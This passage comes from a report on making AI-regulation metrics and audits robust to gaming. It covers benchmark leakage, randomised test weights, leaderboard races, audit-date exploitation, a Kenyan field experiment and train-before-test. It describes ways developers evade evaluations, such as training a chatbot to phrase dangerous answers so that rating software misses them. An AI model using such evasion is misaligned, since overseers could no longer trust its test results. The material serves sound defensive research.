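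Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak. With five revealed per round, the limit after ten rounds is 0.19*B*, but the scores are twice as noisy. These results quantify the downside of publishing test items after each round.

### Repairing the test with new kinds of task

New questions of the same kind do not fix this problem, so the evaluator has to move the test towards neglected dangers. In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator discovers one gap in each round and is more likely to find larger gaps. It then shifts a fraction *ρ* of the test towards tasks near that gap.

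The correction shrinks the evaluator's original bias by the fraction *ρ* every round, so when *ρ* is 0.1, about a tenth of the bias is left after 22 rounds. It also makes old tasks a poor guide to new tests, which limits how much a developer can learn. With 20 of 1,000 tasks revealed per round and the same *ρ*, the developer's weight on revealed tasks levels off at about 17 per cent, which it would reach in round ten without the correction. When *ρ* is 0.02, the weight levels off at 50 per cent. Some error may remain if each correction covers only a narrow group of tasks.

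Finding the gaps is the hard part. Truong and colleagues suggest using incident reports, audits of coverage and comparisons of how models rank on different subsets of tasks. They justify their model of discovery by assuming that users encounter all tasks equally often and complain more about worse failures. That may work for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it would work badly for one that helps with an attack, because the user who received the help has no reason to complain. Evaluators also add tasks slowly. HELM, a large public collection of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds annually.

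Truong and colleagues tested these ideas using the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They extracted eight underlying skills from the results and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew four of the skills and could use 90 of the tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the skills, so improving one meant giving up some of another.

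With a published set, performance across all 400 tasks stayed well below the best possible, however many tasks the evaluator published. With a random draw, a developer that knew all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible, while one with narrower knowledge did worse. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the loss kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

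The simulation gave less support to their formula for the best number of tasks to reveal. At a correction rate of 0.01, the formula gave about 10 per round, but the total cost was lowest at 3. At a rate of 0.1, it gave about 12 and the lowest cost was at 34, though many other numbers did almost as well. The direction of the trade-off is more reliable than any particular number. The skills came from real results, but the developer's behaviour followed the theory's assumptions, so the simulation cannot show whether real companies would respond to uncertainty by covering more dangers.

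### Work that nobody can measure

Economists have studied the same difficulty in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In their example, paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores may make the teachers work harder, but it may also make them neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure.

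In a simple version of their model, an agent divides its effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the burden on the agent depends only on the total effort. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then leads the agent to put no effort into the unmeasured one, much as too high a weight on paperwork ended all repair work in the earlier example. With a fixed wage, the agent has no reason to favour either task and can divide its effort as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work.

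An AI developer's safety team might spend half its time making a model refuse known kinds of dangerous request and half looking for new dangers. A regulator can count refusals, but it cannot easily tell whether a fruitless search was thorough. If a licence depends on refusals, the developer has a reason to move staff away from the search. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that incentives for one task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure. A regulator that can measure only part of safety should therefore be cautious about attaching very high stakes to that part.

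They also recommend giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A regulator could apply this by requiring companies to fund a separate team that looks for new dangers, with a protected budget and no role in raising the compliance score. This would help only if the company could not quietly move its best researchers to the team responsible for the score.

### Uncertain weights

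Developers may concentrate on the easiest task even when a regulator can measure every task. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies an agent that has two tasks and alone knows which is easier. An agent that dislikes risk has a reason to work on both if it does not know which will earn the higher reward.

For example, suppose a point of safety takes a developer one unit of effort in biology and two in computer security. If the rule requires a total of 8 points, the developer puts 8 units into biology and none into security. Now suppose the rule requires 4 points in whichever field a coin toss selects after the developer has submitted its model. A developer that worked only on biology would have a one-in-two chance of failing, so to guarantee a pass it must put in 12 units and earn 4 points in each field.

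A developer that cared only about its average score would still choose biology, so the method relies on developers being averse to risk. A large company might not worry about a small fine, but the possible loss of a licence should make it cautious. Ederer and colleagues find that uncertainty about the weights reduces gaming but imposes more risk on the agent. In some environments, a scheme with uncertain weights still outperforms every transparent one and eliminates the losses caused by the agent's private knowledge.

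A public rule with a private draw is enough to get this benefit. Both weights should be equally uncertain, because vagueness about only one would push a cautious developer towards the other, as Efthymiou and colleagues found.

### Competition for rank

The results so far treat each developer separately, but on a leaderboard one developer's gain is another's loss. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this as a game in which the leaderboard's designer first announces how it will test models. The developers, whose rewards depend on rank, then choose how much to spend on raising their scores on that test without improving their models in general.

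Chen and colleagues prove that if developers' choices settle, nobody spends anything on preparing for the test and the ranking is correct. But the choices cannot settle if some developer can overtake the one above it for less than the higher rank is worth. If nobody is preparing for the test, the second-placed developer can spend a little and take first place, so the leader spends a little to win it back. When overtaking again would cost more than first place is worth, the challenger stops spending. The leader no longer needs to spend, so it stops too, and the cycle can begin again. The ranking on the leaderboard therefore depends partly on the stage of the cycle.

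One remedy is entirely public. Before testing, the designer gives every model the same extra training on the type of task in the test. Further training then brings smaller gains, so a lower-ranked model needs much more of it to overtake a higher-ranked one. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect for five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on a test of common-sense reasoning. Without the equal training, 18 further training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of equal training, it would have taken at least 384,668 more. The second figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from extending fitted curves more than a hundredfold beyond the measured training.

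Equal training is a poor fit for some compliance metrics, because a regulator usually wants to know how a model behaves as released, not how it would behave after extra safety training. It fits tests of dangerous capabilities better, because a developer may prefer a low score on them and the regulator wants to know what the model could do if someone trained it further.

A regulator can also avoid the race by using a fixed pass mark, so that one developer's pass does not depend on another's score. Even with a race, developers need not all become alike, because companies respond to more than published tests. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that some developers have kept distinct strengths even as performance at the top has become more closely matched.

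### What secrecy would change

The convexity theorem would still apply to a licence with hidden terms. A developer that is unsure of the terms will average over the possibilities, and the licence's expected value to a mixture is still the average of its expected values to the component models. Secrecy also cannot help regulators measure a task that they otherwise could not. If developers know that no regulator can judge how thoroughly they search for new dangers, hiding the rest of the metric gives them no reason to search harder.

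Hiding the weights also does not help if the test emphasises the wrong things. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which no company can see how much each of 13 benchmarks depends on six capabilities, including reasoning, coding and safety. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers' needs justify, and late in a run they give too little to safety. A company that follows its scores still invests in the wrong mix, because that mix raises its scores.

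The table compares two degrees of secrecy. In both cases the regulator publishes the scoring rule and the threshold.

| Problem | Published pool, private draw | Hidden pool, private draw |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising the exact test items | Solved if the pool is large enough | Solved until items leak |
| Neglecting dangers outside the pool | Remains | Reduced until developers learn what the pool contains |
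| Working only on the cheapest tasks in the pool | Reduced if developers are averse to risk | Reduced if developers are averse to risk |
| Neglecting work that nobody can measure | Remains | Remains |
| Mixing unsafe models to meet a checklist | Remains | Remains |
| Racing for rank | Remains | Reduced, because developers cannot prepare as precisely |

Publicity is thus the main cause of both memorising the test items and neglecting dangers outside the pool. Preventing memorisation requires secrecy only until developers have submitted their models. To prevent neglect, the regulator must hide the pool's contents for years, which conflicts with publishing past items so that outsiders can check the scores. A regulator could compromise by publishing a small random sample of past items and letting independent auditors check the rest in confidence. Even perfect secrecy, though, gives developers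 no reason to guard against a danger that neither they nor the regulator has thought of.

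## Simulations: audit metrics tested against a strategic reporter

Before adopting a metric, a regulator can test it against a computer program that simulates a dishonest firm. The program has access to everything the regulator plans to publish and chooses the reports that suit the firm best. If the simulated firm scores well while doing harm, the metric has a loophole that real firms could also find. If the program finds no loophole, the regulator learns less, because the program tries only the tactics its designers thought of. Simulations can therefore show that a metric's design blocks a particular tactic, but not which tactics real AI developers would use.

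### Equal scores for equivalent items

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a platform that recommends content to a protected group, such as children. Software rates each item's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the platform's audit score is the average rating of everything it shows. The platform passes if its score is at or below a published limit. British and European regulators increasingly treat such scores as evidence of compliance with online-safety law.

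The software reacts to surface details, so it can rate two versions of the same item very differently. In the study's main example, one harmful item is rated 0.95 in its original version and 0.15 in another that might differ only in its caption or thumbnail. With a budget of 0.20, the platform can show children nothing but the second version and still pass.

Burnat and Davidson's repair puts equivalent items into groups and gives every item the highest rating in its group. Both versions then count as 0.95, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the score. The platform can lower its score only by showing less of the group as a whole. If the auditor requires equal ratings within a group and never lowers a rating, no smaller increase would work, because the original version must keep at least 0.95 and the other must match it.

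The auditor publishes the groups and the method used to form them, including the kinds of change it considered, the features that must stay the same, and how sure reviewers had to be that two items were equivalent. One group comes from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, and contains four statements of hatred for women that are nearly identical except for the verb. The platform knows the ratings, the groups and the budget before it acts, so the scheme works under full disclosure.

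### A cap on harm

The repaired score also limits how much harm a passing platform can do. Coverage is the lowest rating of any harmful group, which is 0.85 in the main example. A platform that showed only harmful items would therefore score at least 0.85, and in general

harmful share of what the platform shows ≤ audit score ÷ coverage

With a budget of 0.20, the harmful share of a passing platform is at most 0.20/0.85, or 0.235. Without the repair, the auditor has to divide by the lowest rating of any single harmful item, which is 0.10. The cap is then 2.0, which rules out nothing because no share can exceed 1.

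The simulated platform chose from four harmless items and three harmful ones, each of which had two versions. It maximised a benefit such as viewing time within the budget of 0.20.

| How the auditor rates an item | Harmful share | Benefit to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rating | 1.00 | 0.820 |
| Average rating in its group | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| Highest rating in its group | 0.074 | 0.672 |

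The platform mixes its most profitable harmless item, rated 0.14, with its most profitable harmful one, which now counts as 0.95. If the mixture averages 0.20, the harmful item can make up at most (0.20 − 0.14)/(0.95 − 0.14) of it, which gives the figure of 0.074. Averaging the ratings within each group also makes swapping pointless, but the harmful item then counts as only 0.55, so about twice as much of it fits within the budget.

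In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the harmful share averaged 1.00 with the original ratings and 0.116 with the repaired ones. These figures depend on how the researchers built the catalogues, giving every harmful item a low-rated version and keeping coverage at 0.75 or above. They show how far a platform could exploit the loophole where it exists, but not how common the loophole is. The cap is a theorem and holds for every possible mixture, whatever the platform wants.

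A single blind spot in the software can make the cap useless. If one harmful group has no version rated above 0.05, the cap for the whole catalogue rises to 0.20/0.05, or 4. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to report such groups separately as uncertified until the software improves.

The auditor also has to know which groups are harmful to calculate coverage. An auditor that knew this for every group could ignore the ratings and count how often the platform shows harmful items. The cap is therefore most useful when people have judged only a sample of groups and the auditor has good reason to think coverage is no lower in the other groups.

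### Wrong groups and new items

The cap becomes looser if a group mixes harmful and harmless items or the auditor mislabels a group. Burnat and Davidson account for this by adding the possible error to the cap. With coverage of 0.90 and an error rate of at most 0.18 for every item, a budget of 0.20 caps the expected harmful share at 0.20/0.90 + 0.18, or 0.40. If every group were unmixed and correctly labeled, the cap would be 0.22.

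The error rate has to hold for each item separately, because the platform chooses which items to show. Suppose reviewers label 99 of 100 items correctly but pass one harmful item as harmless. The average error is 1 per cent, yet a platform that shows only that item has a harmful share of 100 per cent. Checking every item need not take long. Burnat and Davidson estimate that three judgements on each of 20 items would take about an hour of work in total, but they have not tried the procedure on a real platform.

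Requiring stricter proof of equivalence can reopen the loophole, even though it may sound cautious. In a smaller example, raising the required confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 split one harmful pair into two groups. The low-rated version went back to counting as 0.10, and coverage fell from 0.85 to 0.10. A platform would therefore have a reason to lobby for the stricter standard.

The guarantee covers only items on the published list. If a platform can make new versions of an item by a known kind of change, the auditor can add them all to the groups in advance. Burnat and Davidson do not analyze versions that nobody anticipated. This gap is wider for a chatbot than for a recommender, because a chatbot writes new answers instead of picking from a catalogue. A developer could train its chatbot to phrase dangerous answers in ways that the rating software misses, and no published group would contain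 them.

The same idea is easier to apply to test questions. An auditor could write many versions of one dangerous request and score the whole group by the chatbot's most harmful answer. A chatbot that refuses one wording but answers another would get no credit for the refusal.

### Misreports in repeated audits

A firm that reports regularly can also choose when to misreport and how much evidence to give. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026), Burnat and Davidson simulate a firm that reports a rate in each of 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. A higher rate makes the firm look better. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true rate and flags the report if the gap is larger than chance would explain. For a reported rate *p* from *n* cases, the margin is

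1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a reported rate of 0.5, the margin is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. An auditor will therefore flag an overstatement of 0.05 if the firm reports on 1,000 cases and accept it if the firm reports on 100.

This lets the firm escape either by overstating its rate in rounds that nobody audits or by leaving out most of its cases so that the overstatement looks like chance. Auditing every round stops only the first tactic.

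Burnat and Davidson ran each combination of tactic and audit policy 30 times. The table shows when the auditor first flagged a firm that overstated its rate by 0.05 and knew the audit policy, including any dates fixed in advance.

| Audit policy | Overstates every round, 1,000 cases | Overstates only when no audit is due, 1,000 cases | Overstates every round, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in round 6 | Round 6 | Never | Never |
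| Every third round | Round 3 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | Round 2.3 on average | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a floor of 500 cases | Round 3 | Never | Round 3 |
| Rounds 5 and 9, with escalation | Round 5 | Never | Never |

A sample floor keeps firms from using a small sample to hide an overstatement, because the auditor flags any audited report with fewer than 500 cases. With 500 cases the margin is 0.044, so an overstatement of 0.05 still exceeds it. But the floor also flags honest firms with few cases, such as a small developer whose product has few users.

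Under escalation, the auditor checks every later round once a gap exceeds 0.04, which limits the damage from a firm that overstates constantly. Overstating by 0.05 in a round with 1,000 cases misrepresents 50 of them. A firm that does this every round misrepresents 400 cases in unaudited rounds if audits come every third round, but only 200 under escalation.

Escalation did not help against the other two tactics. A firm reporting on 100 cases triggered the extra audits, and the auditor then checked eight rounds and flagged none, because the margin stayed wide. A firm that knew the two scheduled audit dates reported honestly on both, never triggered the extra audits, and misrepresented 500 cases in the other ten rounds.

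With tighter margins, the auditor would catch more misreports but also accuse more honest firms. In a separate test, the auditor flagged about 5 per cent of honest reports by chance alone, so 16 to 20 per cent of honest firms had at least one false alarm over four audits. Widening the margin to allow for repeated audits cut this to 4 to 6.5 per cent. It also delayed detection of a firm that calculated its rate in five defensible ways and reported the highest. With audits every third round, the average delay was a round and a half.

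None of the five policies detects an overstatement small enough to stay within the margin. With 1,000 cases a round and a rate near 0.5, a firm could add 0.03 in all 12 rounds without the auditor flagging it. It would misrepresent 360 cases in total, nearly as many as a firm that adds 0.05 in eight unaudited rounds. An auditor could catch this by pooling reports, since the margin for the average gap over four audited rounds is 0.015.

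### Public and private audit dates

The firm that overstated only between audits escaped detection because it knew the audit dates. Burnat and Davidson repeated the test under a public rule with a private draw, where the firm knew that the auditor would choose four of the 12 rounds at random but not which ones. A firm that overstated in every round lasted until round 2.3 on average before the auditor flagged it. A firm that guessed which four rounds would be audited, reported honestly in those and overstated in the rest lasted until round 3.1 on average. The auditor caught both firms in all 30 runs.

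This result is expected, because the second firm escapes only if it guesses all four dates, and the chance of that is 1 in 495. A firm that overstates in just one round would have a two-in-three chance of escaping. The benchmark doesn't include such a firm, and it gives neither side any payoffs, so it cannot show how much gaming would remain worthwhile. If the firm keeps its gain when caught, a single overstatement is unprofitable only if the penalty is more than three times that gain.

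If the number of audits is fixed at four, a firm also knows after its fourth audit that no more will come, with an average of 1.6 rounds remaining. The auditor can avoid this by deciding each round separately, with a one-in-three chance of an audit, and by making the draw only after the report arrives.

Air-pollution monitoring in the United States offers evidence that real organisations change their behaviour when they can predict monitoring dates. Some monitors run only once every three, six or 12 days (Environmental Protection Agency Office of Inspector General, 2025). In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to study a one-day-in-six schedule and found that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. He traced the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days. The cuts were largest when a city was at high risk of breaching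 the legal standard, which suggests that the response is stronger when the stakes are higher.

The watchdog found that fine-particle pollution was 9 per cent higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off, Paul Bergstrand reports in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). But pollution was also 4 per cent higher when monitors on a daily schedule were off, so the published dates probably do not explain all of the 9 per cent. The agency had posted its schedule online, according to E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*, but the watchdog found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

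### Combining many tests into one rank

When a metric combines many tests, the formula for combining them affects how many a developer must game. Gordienko and colleagues also studied BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, using the real scores of 4,507 models. As in their MMLU analysis in the previous section, they assumed that training on a task produces a perfect score on it. The table gives the median share of tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

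| Test set and models | Ranked by average score | Ranked by mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, all models | 54% | 92% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter | 38% | 75% |
| MMLU, all models | 28% | 78% |
| MMLU, top quarter | 11% | 37% |

The average is easier to rig because inflating scores on a few tasks can raise it substantially. Suppose a model averages 0.60 over 24 tasks and the leader averages 0.70. The model needs 24 × 0.10 = 2.4 more points in total to match the leader. If it scores 0.2 on each of three hard tasks, raising those three scores to 1.0 is enough.

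Under mean win rate, a perfect score on a task is worth no more than a narrow first place. Suppose the developer's model beats 70 per cent of its rivals on each of 24 tasks and the leader beats 95 per cent. The model's total deficit is 24 × 0.25, or 6. First place on a task reduces that deficit by only 0.30, so the developer has to train on 20 tasks to close it.

The assumption of perfect scores is strong but not absurd. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored over 99 per cent on a reading-comprehension test after deliberate overfitting. GPT-4o, the best model on the official leaderboard, scored 80.4 per cent. In another of the paper's comparisons, however, the overfitted GPT-2 scored only 13.5 per cent on the same test.

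Even the larger shares may not deter a developer that has all the questions. The 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard contain only 5,761 questions, so training on all of them takes little more compute than training on half. Ranking by win rate may help detection more than deterrence, since a developer that trains on more tasks leaves more evidence.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that choosing the cheapest tasks to train on under mean win rate is in a class of problems with no known efficient general method. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they solved the problem exactly for every model, and their whole analysis took at most two hours on a laptop.

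Mean win rate can also be gamed in a way that their calculation leaves out. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) points out that a developer can move its model to first place by entering many others that are almost as good. Suppose model P beats model Q on two of three tasks, giving P a mean win rate of 67 per cent and Q 33 per cent. Q's developer then enters two copies of Q, each slightly worse than the last on every task. Q beats both copies on all three tasks, while P beats them on only two. Q's win rate rises to 78 per cent and P's stays at 67 per cent, so Q takes first place without any further training.

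This can happen by accident when a company releases several sizes of one model. In the HELM collection, the top two models changed places depending on whether the comparison included a weaker model from one of their developers. A newer version of HELM switched to average scores in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared. A regulator that wanted the protection of win rates could compare every developer's model with a fixed set of reference models that no company could add to.

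### Publishing how much rigging a result can survive

A regulator can also publish how much rigging it would take to overturn a result. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) does this for comparisons between two AI models, such as those on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If one model wins 600 of 1,000 votes, its lead is genuine unless at least 200 of those wins were forged or at least 100 were losses changed to wins. The paper certifies a lower number, because the lead that remains after the rigging is removed must also be too large to attribute to chance.

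Each certificate states that one model leads another unless more than a given number of records are corrupt. It can still be wrong by chance, but the publisher caps that risk, for example at 5 per cent. The cap holds even if attackers see every published certificate and save all their forgeries for a single burst, so the method does not depend on secrecy.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method by replaying 1.8 million real votes with simulated attacks. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to make standard confidence intervals support a false ranking, while the new certificates stayed valid. On the real votes, the lead of one clearly better model over another could withstand about 2,000 forgeries. In closer contests, on five benchmarks for frontier models, the method could not certify which of the top two was better when it had to cover every pair of models at once.

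A regulator could use the same approach for a metric that relies on user complaints or incident records, and publish each passing result with the number of records that could be corrupt without changing it. This would help little against a developer that had trained on all the published test questions, because all its answers would then count as corrupt.

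## Experiments: published payment rules in Kenya and equal preparation of language models

A rule designed to account for gaming needs a trial on people with money at stake, because real people may find tricks that no simulation includes, misunderstand the rule or not bother to respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe such a trial in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. To their knowledge, nobody had previously put this kind of rule into practice and measured how well it worked.

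### An app that paid people according to a prediction

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app decides how much to lend people based on how they use their phones. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Borrowers have a reason to game the score even when the lender keeps its rule secret. Björkegren and colleagues cite a fraudster who spent months working out one lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

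Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, the researchers recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. The app paid them each week, because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans. In the final stage, the payment depended on a prediction of a personal characteristic, such as income. The researchers knew each person's true characteristics, mostly from a survey at enrolment, so they could tell how far each payment was from the correct one.

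Participants received one of three kinds of task each week:

- In a control week, they earned a fixed sum however they used their phones.
- In a simple week, they earned a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call (a shilling was worth about one US cent). The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random.
- In a complex week, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

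Björkegren and colleagues designed the rules using data from the control and simple weeks, and tested them in the complex weeks. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), they explain that they used focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour, then discussed such methods with every participant. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers to find the weak points in a computer system.

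### Measuring the cost of changing each behaviour

The control weeks measured how each person normally used their phone, and the simple weeks measured how much a given reward changed that. Björkegren and colleagues assumed, as Frankel and Kartik do, that each further change costs more than the last. In their model, changing a behaviour by *d* units costs ½*cd*²/*g*, where *c* is the difficulty of the behaviour and *g* is the person's gaming ability. Someone who earns *b* per unit changes the behaviour by *gb*/*c* units, because beyond that point the next unit would cost more than *b*.

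The table gives some of the estimated difficulties and the response each implies for a person with a gaming ability of 1, which is about average.

| Behaviour | Difficulty *c* | Extra actions per week for a reward of one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

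Some of these estimates are rough. In a direct comparison of rewarded and unrewarded weeks, a reward of one cent per text produced 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. The data supported the assumption about the shape of the costs fairly well, since responses were roughly proportional to the reward, although people reacted less to deductions than to bonuses.

Gaming ability also varied, with people at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced had only a 9 per cent advantage, so survey answers were not enough to identify most of the skilled gamers.

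People's responses differed most for behaviours that were easy to change on average, while nearly everyone had trouble changing the difficult ones. In the theory described earlier, these differences make a published metric less informative. The Kenyan data suggest that features that are hard to game may also be about equally hard for everyone to game, which would make it easier for a regulator to choose what to measure.

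### Computing the strategy-robust rule

Both kinds of rule multiply each of a person's behaviours by a weight, then add the results and a constant *a*. For the ordinary rule, the researchers chose the weights that best predicted the characteristic from behaviour in control weeks. They used LASSO, a standard regression method that drops weak predictors.

For the strategy-robust rule, they chose the constant and weights that minimised the average of

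(*y* − *a* − Σ *b*ₖ(*x*ₖ + *gb*ₖ/*c*ₖ))²

Here *y* is the payment the person should get, *x*ₖ is the person's normal level of behaviour *k*, and *b*ₖ is its weight. The term *gb*ₖ/*c*ₖ is the expected gaming, so the method evaluates every candidate rule on the behaviour that rule would cause. Because nobody knows a new person's gaming ability *g*, the calculation averages over many possible values.

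The researchers limited each rule to three behaviours so that participants could understand it on a small screen. The two rules for predicting income used these weights, in cents per action.

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | Not used |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | Not used | −0.121 |

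The robust rule puts almost three quarters less weight on texts sent, but only 13 per cent less on calls, because calls are much harder to fake. It also uses evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change, in place of texts received.

### Hidden and disclosed rules compared

In the final weeks, the researchers randomly chose which characteristic each participant would imitate, which of the two rules would set their pay, and whether that rule was disclosed. Participants with a hidden rule learned only which characteristic the app rewarded. Those with a disclosed rule also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. Nobody received a task with a hidden rule after seeing the formula for the same characteristic.

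People who did not know the rule were poor at guessing it. About 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against the rule's incentives, compared with 26 per cent when people could see the formula.

The next table combines the results for all the characteristics. The error is the root mean squared difference, in dollars, between what people received and what they should have received.

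| Situation | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed, as the model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Rule disclosed, as observed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The robust rule, when disclosed, had an error 9.3 per cent above that of the hidden ordinary rule (standard error 4.2 points). Switching rules therefore removed 59 per cent of the error added by disclosure, though with a standard error of 18.7 points the true share could be much lower or higher. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.495).

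The model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated the error of the ordinary rule. In the paper's 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues suggest that their method works by avoiding rules that invite gaming, and does not need to predict exactly how much gaming a bad rule would cause. If so, rough estimates of gaming costs may be enough, as they were in Hardt and colleagues' spam test.

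The appendix also gives two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The researchers chose characteristics partly because the two rules for them differed, which probably favoured cases where gaming matters. They also repeated the comparison using only people who had never earned a reward for the behaviours in the rule they faced. Under disclosure, the robust rule still did better, with an error of 4.11 against 4.68 for the ordinary rule. But both rules had larger errors when hidden, 4.41 for the robust rule and 5.12 for the ordinary one. The hidden figures are imprecise, so this may be chance, but it makes the 23 per cent loss of accuracy from transparency less certain than the robust rule's advantage.

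Neither rule was accurate in absolute terms. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, and the average payment under disclosure was about $4, so the typical error was as large as the payment. The experiment shows that a designer can reduce the damage from disclosure, but it does not show that the resulting metric will be good enough to decide who gets a licence.

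### From phone users to AI developers

A regulator could follow the same procedure by measuring what it costs developers to fake each indicator, then choosing weights that will be accurate after developers have responded. The size of the benefit is harder to predict from the Kenyan experiment because the stakes there were low. Participants could earn at most about $10 a week, and in the income task the ordinary rule paid less than half a cent for each text not sent. An AI developer might gain or lose its main market. It would then be worth paying for an expensive new technique that makes all later gaming cheap, as the fraudster did with his SIM cards, and costs measured at low stakes would be far too high an estimate. Participants also had only a week to respond to each rule, whereas a developer can practise for months.

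Much of the robust rule's success came from allowing for differences in gaming ability. When Björkegren and colleagues left the unexplained differences out of their model, it predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than a model with no gaming. They could estimate the spread of ability from more than a thousand people, but a regulator would have perhaps 20 developers. One person with an unusual trick would hardly affect an average over a thousand people, but a developer with one could be the company whose system causes a disaster.

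Random assignment made the Kenyan estimates credible, but a regulator could not easily assign different licensing rules to competing companies at random. It could experiment on copies of models instead. An auditor could spend a fixed budget training each copy to do well on one published test, then check whether its score on a private test of the same behaviour also improved. If only the published score rose, that rise would be gaming, and the amount spent to produce it would be an estimate of the gaming cost. This estimate would include the technical cost but not a company's reluctance to cheat or its fear of exposure.

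Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than measuring them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The costs implied by their answers correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured ones. Yet in a simulation of the income task, a rule based on these guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave, though for intelligence it achieved none. A regulator could therefore start from engineers' estimates of how hard each indicator is to fake, but the estimate for any given indicator might not help.

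The Kenyan results also cannot show how often a public rule would lead developers to make their systems safer. Sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer, so every response to the income rule was gaming rather than improvement.

### Training on the test task

An evaluator could give every model the same preparation before scoring it, instead of estimating how much each developer has prepared for the test. Chen and colleagues analysed this remedy for leaderboards. The aim is to counter "training on the test task", in which a developer uses its knowledge of a test to train a model on that kind of question. This differs from contamination, in which the test's own questions end up in the training data. A developer that knows a test will contain multiple-choice questions on law can train on thousands of similar questions, even if the evaluator draws the actual ones privately.

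*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) credits the remedy, train-before-test, to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. In its original form, the evaluator trains each model on example questions with correct answers before testing it.

A made-up case shows how equal preparation can remove the advantage of private preparation. Suppose familiarity with a test can add up to 20 points to a model's score. Model P has an underlying ability of 60 and has gained 18 points from its developer's preparation. Model Q has an underlying ability of 65 and has gained 3.

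| Model | Ability | Score when tested directly | Score after full preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 78 | 80 |
| Q | 65 | 68 | 85 |

The ranking reverses because P has almost nothing left to gain from familiarity. If the extra training had added the same number of points to both models, P would have stayed ahead. The method therefore works only if preparation has diminishing returns and the evaluator gives every model enough of it that more would barely help. It would not remove the advantage of a model that had memorised the answers to the actual test, because the other models would still not know them.

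Wang and Heckel report that this supervised version removed apparent performance gaps between newer and older models and made rankings more consistent across related tests. Two tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models in roughly the same order. If they do not, at least one is probably measuring something else, such as familiarity with its format. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because two tests can share a flaw.

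### Preparation without a training set

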